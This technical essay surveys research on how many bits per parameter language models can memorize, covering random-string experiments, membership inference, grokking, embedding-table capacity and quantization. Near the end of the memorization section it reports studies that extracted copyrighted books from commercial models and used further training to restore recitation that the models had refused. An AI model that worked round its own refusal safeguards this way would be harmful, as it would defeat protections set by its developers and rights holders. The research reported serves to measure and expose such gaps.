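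The synthetic biographies are denser than that. Anya's has 54 words and carries between 52 and 62 bits, depending on how many people are in the dataset, so it holds about one bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks together would contain roughly 20 billion bits and wouldn't fit in the model, although Wikipedia alone would fit easily. Ordinary prose is probably less dense than a list of random facts, since much of it explains or repeats things, so the estimate could well be right.

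The answer also depends on what counts as knowledge. Lu and colleagues estimate that memorizing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database and sister project of Wikipedia, would take a model with about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A 7-billion-parameter model would have less than one bit for each fact. Many of those facts are details, such as catalogue numbers, that no encyclopedia article would mention. Storing a text's exact wording also takes more bits than storing only its facts. At the compression rate Delétang and colleagues reached with Llama 2 7B, and assuming six bytes per word, the text of Wikipedia would take about 19 billion bits.

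Even if the facts would fit, a model would need unusual training to learn them. Writing out 20.5 billion words 1,000 times makes about 20 trillion words, though facts that already recur in the books would need fewer rewrites. The Qwen3 models of 2025 trained on 36 trillion tokens in total, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Developers don't train models this way. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in the data for OLMo 2, an open model. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model probably holds far less of Wikipedia than it has room for.

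## Random strings, real text and the move from memorizing to generalizing

A model predicts some words of a web page correctly because it has learned English, and others because it has stored information about that particular page. Morris and colleagues define these two kinds of information as separate quantities and measure both in bits.

### Unintended memorization and generalization

Let X be the training data, Θ the process that produced it, and Θ̂ the trained model. H(X) is the entropy of the data, and H(X | Θ̂) is the entropy that remains for someone who has the model. The difference is all the information the model holds about its data:

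total = H(X) − H(X | Θ̂)

Part of this total would help with any text from the same source. To leave that part out, Morris and colleagues ask how much the model adds for someone who already knows the process:

unintended memorization = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

The rest of the total is generalization.

These formulas average over all the datasets the process could have produced, but a tester has only one model and one text. Morris and colleagues therefore switch to the length of the text's shortest description, which they estimate with codelengths. They compute one codelength with the trained model and another with a reference model, which stands in for the process. Unintended memorization is the codelength under the reference model minus the shorter of the two.

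Suppose a passage takes 704 bits to write down with no model, 250 bits with the reference model and 180 bits with the trained model. The trained model holds 524 bits about the passage, of which 70 are unintended memorization and 454 are generalization. If the trained model had needed 300 bits, the reference model's code would have been shorter, and unintended memorization would have been zero.

The amount of memorization measured depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues use either a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset, or an "oracle", the model that compresses the test text best. Both have trained on the passages being tested and a great deal of other text. If a famous passage appears so often that the reference model has memorized it too, the method counts that memorization as generalization.

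### Filling a model with random strings

Morris and colleagues knew exactly what process generated their random strings. They built each string from 64 tokens, drawing every token independently from a list of 2,048 with equal probability, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. Studying a million of these strings doesn't help predict the next one, so there is nothing to generalize. If a trained model can encode a string from its training data in fewer than 704 bits, the reduction must come from information about that string stored in its weights.

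The team trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on datasets of many sizes. Each model trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings. Models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off, and the team took the highest value as the model's capacity.

One check varied the length of the strings instead of their number. A model with about 670,000 parameters trained on 4,096 strings. With 4 tokens per string, the model stored 173,000 of the dataset's 180,000 bits. With 64 tokens, it stored 2.29 million of 2.88 million bits, and with 256 tokens, it stored only 2.44 million of 11.5 million.

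A straight line through the results for all the models gives the headline figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The individual models vary more than this suggests. These are their capacities at 16-bit precision, in bits per parameter:

| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.94 | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.37 | 3.39 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
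| 8 | 2.86 | 3.19 | 3.49 | 3.65 |

Width is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token. The mean capacity is 3.51, and at 32-bit precision individual models range from 3.02 to 4.23. The models with the lowest capacities in the table have the most lopsided shapes, one very shallow and wide and the other deep and narrow.

Some of the variation may come from training, which doesn't always find the best weights. With 8 million strings, one model stored little more than half as much as it did with smaller datasets. Each string had appeared only about 256 times in training, and Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have brought the amount stored closer to the model's capacity.

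### Why experiments disagree about capacity

Morris and colleagues describe the earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter as an estimate made through quantization. But Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that figure from codelengths, as Morris and colleagues did theirs, so something else must explain the gap between the two estimates.

One difference is what the models had to store. Every token in a random string counts towards the total, but a biography contains many words that carry no facts, and the model has to learn to predict those even though they don't count. Varied wording probably isn't the reason, because Allen-Zhu and Li also measured about 2 bits per parameter when each person had a single fixed biography.

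The two experiments also differ in how often they repeat the data. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each fact 1,000 exposures. A model with 7 million parameters can hold about 36,000 random strings, and a million training steps on that many strings give each one more than 50,000 exposures. The experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell how much each difference matters.

Measured capacity isn't always high on random data. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The most common sequence appeared 100,000 times as often as the rarest, much as a few words dominate ordinary language. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but it was only about 1 bit per parameter in 12-layer models and 0.5 in one-layer models. The rarest sequences appeared only about 40 times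 in the longer of these training runs. The study also counted a sequence as memorized only if the model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly, so partly learned sequences added nothing to the measured capacity.

Song and Ye got their figure of 0.785 bits per parameter with the same basic method as Morris and colleagues. Their models learned a random label for each random input, and only the label counted toward the information stored. They also trained the models with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Both are common techniques that discourage memorization.

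| Study | Data | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in invented biographies | 1,000 exposures per fact | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | A million steps, equal frequencies | About 3.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of 100 bits | Very unequal frequencies | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

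The highest of these figures is the safest one to use for capacity accounting, although a developer who trained a model specifically to fill its weights might store more.

### What happens with real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token pieces of web text, after carefully removing duplicates. As they increased the amount of text, total unintended memorization rose at first, as it had with the random strings. Once the data exceeded the model's capacity, the model memorized fewer bits per example as they added more text.

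Eventually the total fell too. Morris and colleagues explain that the model replaces details of particular examples with patterns that help on many examples at once. Random strings have no such patterns, so a full model can only spread the same number of bits across more strings. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly argues that in real models, structured knowledge leaves little room for random facts.

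The change also shows up in the test loss, the average codelength of text that the model has not trained on. More training data usually lowers the test loss, but here it rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset was larger. Researchers call this double descent, because the loss can fall, rise and fall again. Morris and colleagues measured the dataset's size in bits, using the reference model's compression, and found that double descent began where that size equaled the model's capacity.

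Their explanation is that a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them, and the shared information is general. This fits the text results well, but random strings produced double descent at the same point, even though they contain nothing general to learn. On new random strings, the best a model can do is give every token the same probability, and a model that has memorized other strings may make confident wrong predictions instead. Part of the improvement in test loss could therefore come from the model making fewer of these predictions, without learning any new skill.

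Models also don't divide their memory evenly among examples. In a model with 20 million parameters, the most memorized examples were those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in this mostly English dataset. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full when given only its first token. A model that stores a few bits per example on average can therefore still have stored a handful of examples almost completely.

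### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

If a model has stored something about a text, its predictions for that text should be slightly better than for similar text that was not in its training data. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a text was in the training data. In the simplest version, a tester picks a cutoff and guesses that every text with a loss below it was in the data.

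Morris and colleagues score these guesses with F1, which combines how many of the training texts the tester finds with how many of the tester's positive guesses are right. In their setting, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They fitted this curve to their results:

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve, and r is proportional to the size of the dataset divided by the model's capacity. The published formula inverts this ratio, which would make membership easiest to detect in very large datasets, but the paper's own predictions fit the version above. F1 is near 1 when the dataset is very small compared with the model and falls to 0.5 as the dataset grows.

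The team tested the law on models larger than those used to fit it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they chose three datasets for which the law predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and they observed 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. The middle prediction was less accurate for a model with 124 million parameters, which scored 0.66 instead of 0.75. The largest dataset for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 64 tokens per example, had only about 7 tokens per parameter. Current models train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the law predicts that this test does no better than chance on an average example.

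Other tests do a little better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Because some texts are easier to predict than others, they compared the target model's loss on each text with the losses of 128 reference models, only some of which were trained on that text. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is again chance. With one pass through the data at 20 tokens per parameter, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. For one small model, passing twice through half the data raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

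These results show that a poor score on the simple loss test doesn't mean a model has stored nothing about its examples. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a real model retains from seeing a document once. They repeated an official training stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B, adding thousands of documents to the stage's 50 billion tokens. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair matched for source, length and difficulty. For comparison, they used the developer's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents.

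One exposure to a new document improved the model's predictions by an average of 0.0221 nats per token, or about 32 bits per 1,000 tokens. The effect varied so much between documents that, even with the ideal comparison model, the main test caught only 3.8% of inserted documents at a 1% false alarm rate. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a whole collection 80% of the time. When the team inserted scientific papers more than once, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, and the test began to catch most individual papers somewhere between four and eight exposures.

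The same experiment shows why it matters to separate memorization from generalization. After a single exposure to a scientific paper, the model predicted it better than its held-out partner by 0.0232 nats per token. But papers that the team never inserted also became easier to predict, by 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the model had trained on other papers like them. Without a matched comparison, the team could have mistaken this larger gain from generalization for memory of a particular paper.

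### Grokking and the race between two ways of learning

Grokking is a long delay between a model fitting its training data and doing well on unseen data. In the 2025 version of their paper, Morris and colleagues write that grokking begins when the model's capacity fills up. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word "grokking" from its abstract and says that models begin to generalize at that point.

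Running out of room to memorize, the cause both versions suggest, does not fully explain why models start to generalize. In Song and Ye's experiments, models with room for every training example often generalized without memorizing them all first. For division modulo 107, the training answers contain about 38,000 bits if treated as random. A model with 137,000 parameters had room for nearly three times as much, yet in at least one of its ten training runs it generalized without any delay.

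Song and Ye propose that memorizing and generalizing race each other. They measured how long models took to get 99% of unseen division problems right. They then trained the same models on random labels containing as much information as the division answers, and measured how long the models took to memorize 99% of them. Random labels follow no rule, so the second measurement captures only memorization.

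Memorization slows down sharply as the model gets closer to full. If f is the fraction of capacity that the data would take up, the number of passes through the data was roughly

passes ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

for values of f up to about a half. By this formula, data that would take up a tenth of the model's capacity needs about 37 passes, while data that would take up half needs about 3,100. Time to generalize also falls with model size, but much more gently, roughly halving when the number of parameters doubles.

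A small model generalizes first because memorizing would take too long, even though it has the capacity to memorize. A larger model memorizes first and only later does well on unseen problems, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye used the size at which memorizing and generalizing take equally long to predict the size at which grokking becomes consistent. The predicted and observed sizes put the ten primes in almost the same order, but the predictions were typically about 48% too large.

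In the race account, the fitted curves never cross for primes above about 168, so no size of model should grok consistently. The container picture gives no reason to expect this. The team found some exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none in the sizes they tried at 193, 197 and 199. This is good evidence for the race account in tiny models doing modular arithmetic, though its settings need recalibrating for each new task. It is unknown whether the same curves describe language models.

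The two accounts are compatible if running out of capacity is an extreme case of the race between memorizing and generalizing. Memorizing slows as capacity runs out, so generalizing overtakes it by the time the model is full, and often earlier. Spare capacity therefore doesn't show that a model is still memorizing or that it has failed to learn a general procedure, and a tester can't assume that a model must fill up before it acquires a new skill.

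Nguyen and colleagues found that models can also get better at memorizing. After 40,000 training steps, they replaced all the random sequences with new ones. The models' accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once. So a model can learn how to store sequences efficiently even from data with no patterns, and it can reuse that skill on new sequences. The bits-per-parameter figure doesn't include this skill because it counts only information about particular sequences.

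### Where memorized text sits in the weights

If memorized text and general skills occupied separate parts of the weights, testers could measure them separately. Nguyen and colleagues found some separation in their one-layer models. After a model had learned a second set of sequences and forgotten the first, they replaced its feed-forward weights with a copy saved before it trained on the second set, and kept the newer attention weights. The combined model recalled the first set at better than chance. The attention weights had learned a general way of identifying a sequence, and the feed-forward weights held much of the content.

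Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a similar division in OLMo 2 7B, a full-sized language model. Their method uses curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights change slightly in a given direction. The loss on a memorized passage curves sharply in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts rely on remain curved in the average.

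The team ran about 20 million tokens through the model to estimate the average curvature, then used the estimate to split each feed-forward weight matrix into components ranked from most to least curved. They removed the flattest components from three layers. Before the removal, the model could continue nearly all of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue only 3.4% of them, and 16.1% of a separate set of famous quotations.

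The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. The edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept only 74% to 86% on factual questions it had to answer from its weights, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, its reasoning was the same as before until the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but barely changed on the most common kinds of fact.

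These results suggest a spectrum, with recitation at one end, reasoning at the other, and facts and arithmetic in between. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorized some of the sums or because exact calculation needs specialized directions that few other tasks use. The second possibility would make it harder to separate weights used for memorization from weights used for skills, because a rarely used procedure could look much like a memorized passage. So could a hidden capability, since it might well be a rarely used procedure.

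Other evidence suggests that memorized text is harder to isolate. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced how training produces memorization in Pythia, a family of open models. The influences on memorization were spread across the whole network and were strongest in the lower layers and the feed-forward parts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes earlier work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that a model recalls a paragraph through many separate cues and fills in the gaps with its general language ability. A passage stored this way has no separate block of weights. Merullo and colleagues also think that memorization is probably spread widely. Their edit disrupted recitation while leaving most reasoning intact, but this does not show that the two are stored separately.

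### Whole books in real models

When Morris and colleagues trained models on large datasets of deduplicated web text, the models completed training passages word for word hardly more often than passages outside the training data. Generalization therefore explains almost all of this verbatim recall. Real training data is different because popular texts appear in it many times.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, and repeated this throughout the book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 1 in 1,000. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations,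 no passage in these books came close to the threshold.

Most models had memorized little of most books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated an almost perfect copy of the whole book. But it had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from the collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training.

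Capacity doesn't explain this pattern. At roughly 4.3 bits per word, the rate at which Llama 2 7B compresses Wikipedia, the approximately 77,000 words of *Harry Potter* take up about 330,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold more than 400,000 books of that size, more than the entire collection. Models of similar size also memorize very different amounts of the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Cooper and colleagues point to choices made in training, including how often a text is repeated.

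Exact matching also misses text that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that allowing such changes raised the share of Wikipedia passages recoverable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't necessarily remove the text from the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of *Harry Potter* from four commercial models of 2025. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that further training could bring back up to 85% to 90% of some books in models that had refused to recite them at length. The extra training did not include those books, so most of the text must already have been in the weights.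 A test that counted only what such a model recited when asked would have missed nearly all of it.

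## Whether capacity grows in proportion to parameters

Applying a bits-per-parameter figure to a large model assumes that capacity grows in proportion to size. The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits come from experiments on fairly small models. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width, which seems to contradict the assumption. If capacity per parameter really rose that fast, large models could store far more than the earlier figures suggest, and capacity accounting would badly underestimate how much hidden capability they could contain.

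### The search for the smallest model

The facts are triples such as (Paris, capital_of, France), with arbitrary tokens in place of real names. For each combination of one of n entities and one of three relations, a program picks one of the n entities at random as the answer, which makes N = 3n facts. The model gets the first two tokens and has to rank the right third token above all others. It counts as having memorized the dataset only if it gets every fact right.

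For each N, the team looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could do this. They started at a width of 32 and halved it until training failed, then searched between the last success and the first failure for the exact width. Training succeeded if the model got every fact right for 50 steps in a row within 40,000 steps. Every step used the whole dataset, so a model could have up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li allowed. An automatic search chose the learning rate, weight decay and other settings. It tried 60 combinations for each of two ways of lowering the learning rate over time, and ran each combination from three random starting points.

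The smallest width that worked rose from an average of 3.33 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 facts. The data grew about 1,100-fold and the width less than sixfold. The best-fitting curve is

width = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

To compare this curve with others, the team used a lack-of-fit test. Even the right curve would miss some of the measurements, because training from a different starting point can give a different width. The test compares how far a curve misses the average at each size with how much the three runs at that size differ:

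F = [misfit / (m − k)] / [variation between runs / 2m]

Misfit and variation are both sums of squared differences, m is the number of dataset sizes (11), and k is the number of constants in the curve's formula. The test rejects a curve if chance alone would give such a large F less than 5% of the time. It rejected a straight line and a power law (p = 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the power law) but not the logarithmic curve above (p = 0.67). Passing the test means only that a curve is consistent with the data. The result also depends on the largest datasets, since a power law passes too if one excludes datasets with more than 6,240 facts.

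### The counting bound

The number of weights in a transformer layer grows roughly with the square of the width. At 49,920 facts, the smallest successful model had only 4,617 of these weights. This count, which the paper calls P, follows a common convention and leaves out the embedding table. The table has one row for each token, and the length of each row equals the model's width. Every entity in the experiment has its own token, so the table gains rows as the dataset grows.

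The counting argument that Allen-Zhu and Li used for biographies also gives the minimum size of the whole model here. N facts with n possible answers each carry N × log₂ n bits, and T parameters of b bits each can hold no more than b × T, so

N × log₂ n ≤ b × T

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves a version of this bound that also covers imperfect recall. If some facts come up more often than others, a learner with B bits can do no better, on average, than to store roughly the B / log₂ n most frequent facts and nothing about the rest.

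At the largest size in the experiment, n is 16,640, so each fact carries 14.02 bits and the whole dataset carries about 700,000. The 4,617 weights outside the embedding table can hold at most 74,000 bits at 16-bit precision, or 148,000 at 32-bit, so they cannot store all the facts. The embedding table adds 316,217 parameters, for a total of 320,834, which can hold up to 5.1 million bits at 16-bit precision. This is well above the size of the dataset, and the model stores 2.18 bits per parameter.

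The same calculation at other sizes gives:

| Facts | Width | Weights outside the table | Numbers in the table | Bits per weight outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.33 | 183 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.00 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.33 | 2,679 | 29,856 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.00 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

Basareh and colleagues also make this calculation, and their overall figure stays between 2.04 and 2.19 at their six largest sizes. Their test rejects both of the curves they tried in which the figure keeps rising, but does not reject the two in which it levels off.

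### Why a constant figure gives a logarithmic width

The logarithmic width is in fact what a constant number of bits per parameter predicts. Each entity is the subject of three facts, which together carry 3 × log₂ n bits, and each entity adds one row to the table. If nearly all the parameters are in the table and each holds c bits, a row must have a length of about

width ≈ 3 × log₂ n / c

With c = 2.2 and n = 16,640, this gives a width of 19.1, and the measured width was 19. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of rows in the table but adds only one bit to each answer, so the rows barely need to lengthen. Capacity grows exponentially with width because the table grows almost as fast as the data.

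Another experiment in the paper allows a stricter check. It kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed their arrangement, from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. This made the vocabulary 48 times smaller and raised the necessary width from 6 to 45. With 96 entities, the table holds only about a quarter of the parameters, so most of the facts have to go into the layer itself. Yet the overall figure changes little, from 2.2 bits per parameter in the first arrangement to 1.8 in the last.

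The results for depth look much the same when one counts all of the model's parameters. At a fixed width of 8, the largest dataset that a model could memorize rose from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with 16. The test rejected a linear fit, so each added layer brought fewer extra facts than the one before. But including the table, a 16-layer model has only about nine times as many parameters as a one-layer model, and capacity was between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter at every depth tested. Longer training might raise the figures for deep models, which typically needed more than three quarters of the 40,000 steps to converge, compared with half for a single layer.

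Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that the table can store facts in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They prove that if each of N subjects has R facts, a width proportional to R × log N is enough. In their construction, each subject's row contains all its answers, and a small network picks out the one that answers the question. They then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether gradient descent finds the same solution. After training, they froze the model, drew a new set of facts and calculated new rows for the subjects to encode them. The frozen network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it must have learned a general way of reading rows.

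When Ravfogel and colleagues instead filled the table with random numbers and kept it fixed during training, the necessary width grew faster than logarithmically. It grew in proportion to N when one hidden part of the network had a fixed size, and to about the square root of N when that part could widen too. The square-root growth is what the counting bound suggests, because the number of weights outside the table grows with the square of the width. Nichani and colleagues also used fixed random embeddings, and the number of facts their models stored grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Their models could store facts in either the attention or the feed-forward part.

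An ordinary language model has a trained embedding table, but learning about a new person adds no rows to it, because the model represents the new name as a sequence of existing tokens. Once the table is full, the bound requires the rest of the model to grow at least in proportion to the information that part stores. The logarithmic law for width therefore can't continue indefinitely in a model with a fixed vocabulary. In five real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues found some sign that both the embedding table and the rest of the model store facts. A simple probe could read people's attributes from the input embeddings, but it worked much better on the internal state partway through the network, after several layers had processed the name.

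### How much the training matters

Lu and colleagues found the linear relationship between capacity and parameters that Basareh and colleagues set out to challenge. They counted how many facts a model could learn with at least 95% recall in 50 or 200 passes through the data. A line fitted to the smaller models, with up to 38 million parameters outside the embedding table, correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Their estimate that storing Wikidata would take 1,000 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, comes from extending a similar line from small models trained for 100 passes.

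The estimate of 1,000 billion parameters for 15 billion facts comes to about 67 parameters per fact, far more than the counting bound requires. If the answer to every Wikidata question were one of 100 million equally likely items, each fact would carry about 27 bits, and all 15 billion would carry about 400 billion bits. The counting bound would then give a proved minimum of 25 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. A model that stored 2 bits per parameter would need 200 billion. The 1,000 billion estimate is a projection of what one training recipe would achieve after 100 exposures, and better training could presumably lower it.

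Basareh and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and the earlier ones to short training and limited tuning. They have good evidence that tuning matters. When they searched only for the best learning rate and batch size, the width the model needed grew roughly as N to the power of 0.75, so even the weights outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. A single unlucky random batch could also make the loss jump, and the model then took many steps to recover. A poorly tuned experiment can therefore make capacity per parameter appear to fall as models grow. But better tuning doesn't explain the logarithmic law, which appears because the paper doesn't count a table that grows with the data. Lu and colleagues used a fixed vocabulary, so they would have found roughly a straight line even with perfect training.

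The tuning result also casts doubt on the finding by Lu and colleagues that redundant facts, such as a fact and its reverse, save no capacity. Basareh and colleagues tested symmetric relations, in which "A is a sibling of B" implies "B is a sibling of A". With limited tuning, these facts needed the same width as random ones. With the full search, they needed less width on every dataset of 360 facts or more, and so did facts that follow from two others, as when a mother's mother is a grandmother. The inefficiency might therefore come partly from the training, so a tester can't assume that a well-trained model needs as much capacity for redundant facts as for unrelated ones.

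Test scores can't show whether capacity grows in proportion to parameters. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that the quality of factual recall rises with the logarithm of the parameter count across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but capacity could still grow in proportion to size. If a few facts come up very often and most come up rarely, each doubling of capacity adds many facts but may raise the score by only a constant amount.

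### What theory allows

In the 1980s, physicists studied a simpler version of the capacity problem using the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. Each pattern to be stored is a random input with a random label, and the perceptron stores it by outputting the right label. *Storage properties of a quantum perceptron* (2021) recounts that Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns a perceptron could store at most, whatever the learning rule. She calculated the fraction of all possible weight settings that gets every pattern right. This fraction shrinks with each added pattern, and the capacity is the number of patterns at which it reaches zero.

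A perceptron whose weights can take any value can store at most 2 patterns per weight. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) notes that Thomas Cover had reached the same number by a different, geometric argument. Each pattern has a yes-or-no label, which carries one bit, so the limit is 2 bits per weight. This limit comes from the simple way a perceptron uses its weights, since the counting bound sets no limit when a weight has unlimited precision and therefore infinitely many settings. The match with the 2 bits per weight measured in transformers may well be a coincidence, because a transformer uses its weights quite differently.

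If each weight can only be +1 or −1, a counting argument shows that a perceptron can't store more than one random pattern per weight. Krauth and Mézard calculated a smaller limit of about 0.83 patterns per weight, the value given in *Neural networks* (2023), but their method was not a mathematical proof. According to *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019), Ding and Sun later proved that perceptrons can reach this value if a numerical hypothesis holds.

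Deep networks can store much more in each weight. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that about √N parameters are enough to memorize labels for N input sequences, if the vectors that represent the tokens are far enough apart, and that no transformer of this kind can use fewer, up to logarithmic factors. The construction divides the examples into about √N groups and writes all the labels of a group one after another into the digits of a single weight. The network first finds the group an input belongs to, then uses many narrow layers to extract the digits of its label.

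Each of these weights needs about √N bits. Leaving aside logarithmic factors again, a million yes-or-no labels would take roughly 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each, which is still a million bits in total. Kajitsuka and Sato show that if each weight has only B bits, their construction needs about N / B parameters. At 16 bits, that is around 62,500 parameters for a million labels, and the parameter count again grows in proportion to N. The square-root law therefore describes using fewer but more precise parameters, which doesn't reduce the total number of bits. Nichani and colleagues add that networks of this kind are not learnable with low-precision weights.

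### Proved ceilings and trained performance

The only ceiling established here for transformers in general is the counting bound, the number of parameters times the bits in each. The proofs about perceptrons don't extend to deep networks. Kajitsuka and Sato's result rules out a fixed ceiling, such as 2 or 4 bits per parameter, for every transformer at every precision, because the number of bits stored per parameter in their construction rises with the precision of the weights.

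The measured figures, from 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, are the best that particular training methods have reached, and a better method could exceed them. Basareh and colleagues' results with a newer design, OLMo-3, hint at this. It memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of 14.33. The OLMo-3 models store about 5.3 bits per parameter if they use one embedding table for both input and output, as the GPT-2 models do, or about 2.7 if they use two separate tables.

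For a model trained in the ordinary way, it is still reasonable to estimate that capacity grows in proportion to parameters, at a few bits each, and the experiments on width don't contradict this. A tester who needs a guaranteed upper limit has to use the full size of the weights, including the embedding table. The only way to lower that limit without removing parameters is to store each one with fewer bits.

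## What quantization removes and what it leaves

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 112 billion bits to 28 billion, and lowers the guaranteed limit on how much it can contain by the same factor. Many people only run models in this form. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports that Ollama, a popular program for running models on home computers, downloads 4-bit versions of several well-known open models by default. Capacity accounting therefore depends on which of the original model's contents are still in the smaller file.

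### Rounding after training and training at low precision

The simplest quantization method rounds each weight in a trained model to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. If the largest weight in a group has size M, the grid points at N bits are M / 2^(N−1) apart. Removing a bit doubles the spacing, so the grid is 16 times coarser at 4 bits than at 8. A more careful method, GPTQ, quantizes the network layer by layer and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the errors already introduced.

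Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ to round the parameters of their biography models. Rounding to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, even in the fullest models, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The rounding itself caused this loss, since 4 bits per parameter is enough space to store 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need quantization during training.

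In quantization-aware training, the program keeps a precise copy of every weight but makes predictions with rounded ones. Each training step updates the precise copy. Training therefore favours weights that still work after rounding, and developers can discard the precise copy when training ends.

### Models with three-valued weights

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this suggestion on invented biographies, counting bits much as Allen-Zhu and Li did. They trained GPT-2-style models with 2.5 to 50 million parameters at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits per weight, and also with ternary weights. A ternary weight is −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a scale that 64 weights share. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. They trained every model on each person's facts 1,000 times, and every full-load dataset contained 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than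 a model could be expected to store.

The models with about 25 million parameters stored the following, in bits per parameter:

| Precision | Rounded after training with GPTQ | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, changed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
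| Ternary | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

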